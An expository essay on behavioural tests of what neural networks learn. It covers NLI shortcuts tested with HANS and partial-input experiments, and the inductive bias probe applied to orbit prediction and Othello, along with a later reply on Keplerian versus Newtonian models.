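Researchers can avoid assumptions about how a network stores information if they study only its behavior. They can change its inputs, as Niven and Kao did by negating claims, or train it on a few new examples and study how it generalizes from them.

### Sentences that share their words

Each MultiNLI item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and a model has to classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI learn three shortcuts that each lead them to answer "entailment" too often.

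| Shortcut | The premise entails any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

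The training data encourage these shortcuts. In MultiNLI, 2,158 training pairs support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for only half the pairs. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test. *UNMASK* (2026) retested BERT on HANS with three random seeds and tried several methods for correcting its use of shortcuts. The table gives both sets of results. The last column shows the best method that preserved accuracy on entailed pairs.

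| Shortcut | 2019, shortcut right | 2019, shortcut wrong | 2026, shortcut wrong | 2026, corrected, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 5.3% | 34.7% |

BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", though earlier work had found that it is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues infer that BERT probably had this information from pretraining but did not learn from MultiNLI how it bears on entailment. This resembles the bird classifier of Kirichenko and colleagues, which could recognise the birds but often relied on the background. BERT also did better overall than three networks trained only on MultiNLI, but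 McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether its pretraining or its architecture was responsible.

They then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data. BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS, while its MultiNLI score hardly changed. To see whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. In one of these, a passive premise entails the hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT got all of these pairs right before the extra training and none after it. The extra data still contained passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever it saw a passive.

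The extra training had some wider benefit. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and other inference benchmarks. The models did poorly with no solved examples in the prompt and much better with one, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Larger models generally did better. Contamination does not seem to explain this, since a search of the training data for two comparison models found almost no text from HANS. But the solved examples came from the benchmarks, so they may have revealed the traps as well as the answer format. The models were also not fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so the results don't show whether that training would still produce the shortcuts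 in a larger model.

### Answering with part of the input

In a partial-input test, the experimenter removes something that a person would need and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Niven and Kao did this when they trained models on warrants alone. For a benchmark of questions about pictures, the experimenter would leave out the pictures. The result is easiest to compare between models as a share of their performance above chance:

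share kept = (score on partial input − chance) / (score on full input − chance)

With three possible labels, a model that scores 90% on full input and 70% on partial input keeps 65%.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from MultiNLI and ANLI. ANLI is a similar benchmark whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. The table shows how eight large language models performed.

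| Model | MultiNLI, full | Kept without nouns | ANLI, full | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
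| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every model kept more on MultiNLI, though the difference was small for Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering. Grok was tested on only 400 items from each benchmark, so its figures are less certain.

Shortcuts are a better explanation for the difference than memorisation. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 54.3% on MultiNLI and at most 43.1% on ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Models could have memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied, but when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public pretraining data, they found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI items and of more than 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI. Models also did not cope better with missing words when the premise was in the data.

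To rule out memorisation, the test used new items made from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MultiNLI or without its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less on the MultiNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free ones (62% to 74%). This would be expected if the models were using words like "not" and "never", which the second change removes. Only one volunteer checked the label for most of the items. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which might account for some of the difference.

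However, the models scored 93% to 98% on the complete cue-free items, so they could draw the right inference without the cues. Success on partial input shows that a model can pass a benchmark by using a shortcut, but a model that passes may still be able to do the intended task.

A model can also succeed on partial input without using a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from the 1,519 yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering benchmark, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On the three most recent test sets, a simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the wording contained few clues to the answers. The models had most likely learned the biology in pretraining. This is a flaw in the benchmark if BioASQ is supposed to measure reading, but if it is supposed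 to measure biomedical knowledge, it is evidence that pretraining supplied the intended information.

### When an altered test misleads

Unfamiliar inputs can push a model towards one answer. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of them, compared with 52% normally. Judged by raw accuracy, it appeared to keep only 22% of its performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the label with the highest score, and the figure rose to 49%. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from a general preference for one label.

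An altered test can also reveal the answer. To check for memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each benchmark item and had Qwen3.8-27B fill it in. On tasks with two sentences, the model restored 43% to 70% of the words exactly, but many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence, so it could have copied them instead of recalling them from training data. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%.

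If a test contains only the hard cases, a model can score well by reversing its usual answer. On HANS, a model that always answers "non-entailment" correctly labels every pair on which the shortcuts fail. *UNMASK* reports that LEACE, a method that deletes a property from the activations, did well on those pairs but lowered BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs to 72%, so some of the apparent improvement may come from answering "entailment" less often. The overall score can hide the opposite tendency, answering "entailment" too often. BERT's six scores in 2019 average about 55%, close to the 50% that a program would get by always answering "entailment".

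The altered items may also be harder or more ambiguous than the originals. On HANS, paid participants averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the paid participants were about equally accurate whether the shortcuts gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so difficulty alone cannot explain why BERT did much worse on the items where the shortcuts fail.

### The inductive bias probe

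HANS and partial-input tests evaluate a model on a task it has already learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how a pretrained model learns new tasks from very few examples. If the model has learned the structure behind its pretraining data, it should use that structure where the examples don't determine the answer.

Their method, the inductive bias probe, needs a postulated state for each input, meaning the facts that are supposed to matter. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the position on the board. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same position. When the number of states is finite, the probe has five steps:

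1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label a small set of inputs according to their states.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on this set.
4. Record its predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions across all the rounds.

There is no answer key for a state that is missing from the small set, since either label would be consistent with the examples. The probe therefore compares the model's predictions with one another, using two measures:

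R-IB = how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − how often two inputs with different states get the same prediction

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing it. Suppose inputs *a* and *b* have state 1, and inputs *c* and *d* have state 2. There are four ways to label the two states, and each is used in one round.

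| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Ideal predictions for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two pairs share a state, *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, which makes eight comparisons over the four rounds. The model gives *a* and *b* the same prediction twice and *c* and *d* the same prediction four times, so its R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. The other four pairs make 16 comparisons. The model's predictions for *a* match those for *c* and *d* in four of eight comparisons, and its predictions for *b* match those for *c* and *d* in all eight. That makes 12 matches, so its D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

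The ideal predictions have an R-IB of 1. Their D-IB is 0.5 because two different states get the same random label half the time. The model falls short on both measures because it treats *b* as if it had state 2. A model that predicted 0 for everything would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so neither measure is enough alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

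### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues first applied the idea to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for almost all the variation in position. The squared error of its one-step-ahead predictions was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating each planet's last position.

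In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the state, and compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

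They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G**m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. They did this for five random samples of the test data, each standing for a different galaxy, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. The same search on an oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

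Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the transformer lacks Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a formula search can return a different formula each time if the predictions are poor.

The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the planet's mass directly. The transformer could not have worked out that mass from the positions, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the transformer only had to infer the effect of distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

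In a smaller experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions in five orbits and about 2% of the force values. Most of their predictions were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the values were forces, and these models date from 2025.

### Othello and later transfer

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games. Two of the types, the RNN and LSTM, are older designs that read a sequence one item at a time, and two others, both Mamba networks, are their modern relatives. Each network's top predicted move was legal at least 99% of the time.

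In a random sample of games, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore score well by checking whether two lists contain the same moves, without working out the board. To prevent this, the researchers limited the probe's inputs to different orders of one set of ten moves, along with the shorter sequences at the start of each.

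The table compares pretrained networks with networks that learned the probe's tasks from random weights. The last two columns give accuracy on a separate task, which is to judge after each move whether black or white has more pieces.

| Network | R-IB, random start | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, random start | D-IB, pretrained | Piece majority, random start | Piece majority, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
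| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Pretraining left the transformer's R-IB nearly unchanged, at 0.703 compared with 0.708, and lowered its D-IB. In the other networks, R-IB rose and D-IB fell. The probe can detect improvement on both measures, as it did on a simpler task in which a walker moves between five positions on a line. There, pretraining raised the LSTM's R-IB from 0.456 to 0.782 and its D-IB from 0.718 to 0.921.

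Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the low D-IB. The pretrained transformer was worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves (0.458) than boards that allow different ones (0.625). A network can predict legal moves without representing the whole board, and this one seems to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reproduce the whole board, the incorrect boards it produced often still had the same legal moves as the true ones.

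They also report that networks with better probe scores transfer better to three new tasks, including piece majority. They give the correlations between accuracy and a combined score, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating these from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher combined score tended to do worse. This is largely because of the untrained RNN, which was the worst or nearly the worst on every task but has a combined score of 22.8, while no other network exceeds 4.6. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy on the new tasks, at about 0.5 to 0.8, but there are only ten networks and half of them had no pretraining, so the claimed link between the probe and later transfer has little support.

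Pretraining raised accuracy on all three tasks for all five networks, including a 20-point rise for the transformer on piece majority. The answer to that task depends only on the board, so the transformer must have gained something useful for working with boards, although its probe scores did not improve.

The probe's random labels may be part of the reason. Two boards that differ by one piece usually have the same majority, so a network that gives them the same answer will do well on that task. With random labels, giving them the same answer lowers the network's D-IB. The general version of the probe can account for this by restricting the labels to functions that vary smoothly with the state, but the Othello experiment did not use this restriction.

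### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues split each spatial coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

The model had learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover them from the released model's token vectors, with an R² of 0.86. When they plotted the model's representation of a circular orbit, it appeared as four blurred clusters. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or the gravity that depends on them.

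In small experiments on waves, they found that the probe's shortfall followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins therefore reduces the shortfall by about 60%, while doubling the data reduces it by about 55%. In larger experiments, the benefit of more data slowed markedly.

A network can avoid this problem by taking the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. They added noise to the positions during training so the network learned to correct these errors. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than tokens at every data size they tried.

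This still did not produce Newton's law. The remaining factor was the context length, the number of earlier positions available to the network. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position follows from the last two if the time step Δ*t* is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The acceleration depends on the current distance from the sun and the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and the shape of the elliptical orbit, which Kepler had described before Newton explained it.

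| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that training with a short context yields a Newtonian model, which calculates forces, and a long context yields a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to past positions and continues the curve. Long contexts also gave more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore pick the Keplerian one.

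The evidence that the short-context network uses Newton's law is incomplete because it comes from linear probes, which cannot show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network's knowledge of the force is only implicit. The decisive test would be to fine-tune the short-context network on a few forces, as Vafa and colleagues did, and see whether it predicts other forces correctly.

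Their orbits were also simpler because the sun had the same mass in every system, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on position. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest. A network can't infer the strength of the sun's pull from two positions, so in those systems it would need a context of at least three to predict the next position.

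The reply weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, since the original failure depended at least partly on choices about tokens and context. It doesn't challenge the finding that the original model predicted orbits almost perfectly and still failed to generalize correctly from a few forces. The Keplerian networks are another case where accurate prediction did not require Newton's law. Still, an ellipse correctly describes a planet's path, so a network that has learned to fit one has learned something real about orbits. Whether that is enough depends on the target task. Fitting an ellipse would work for forecasting where Mars will be next year, but not for predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine partway through its journey.
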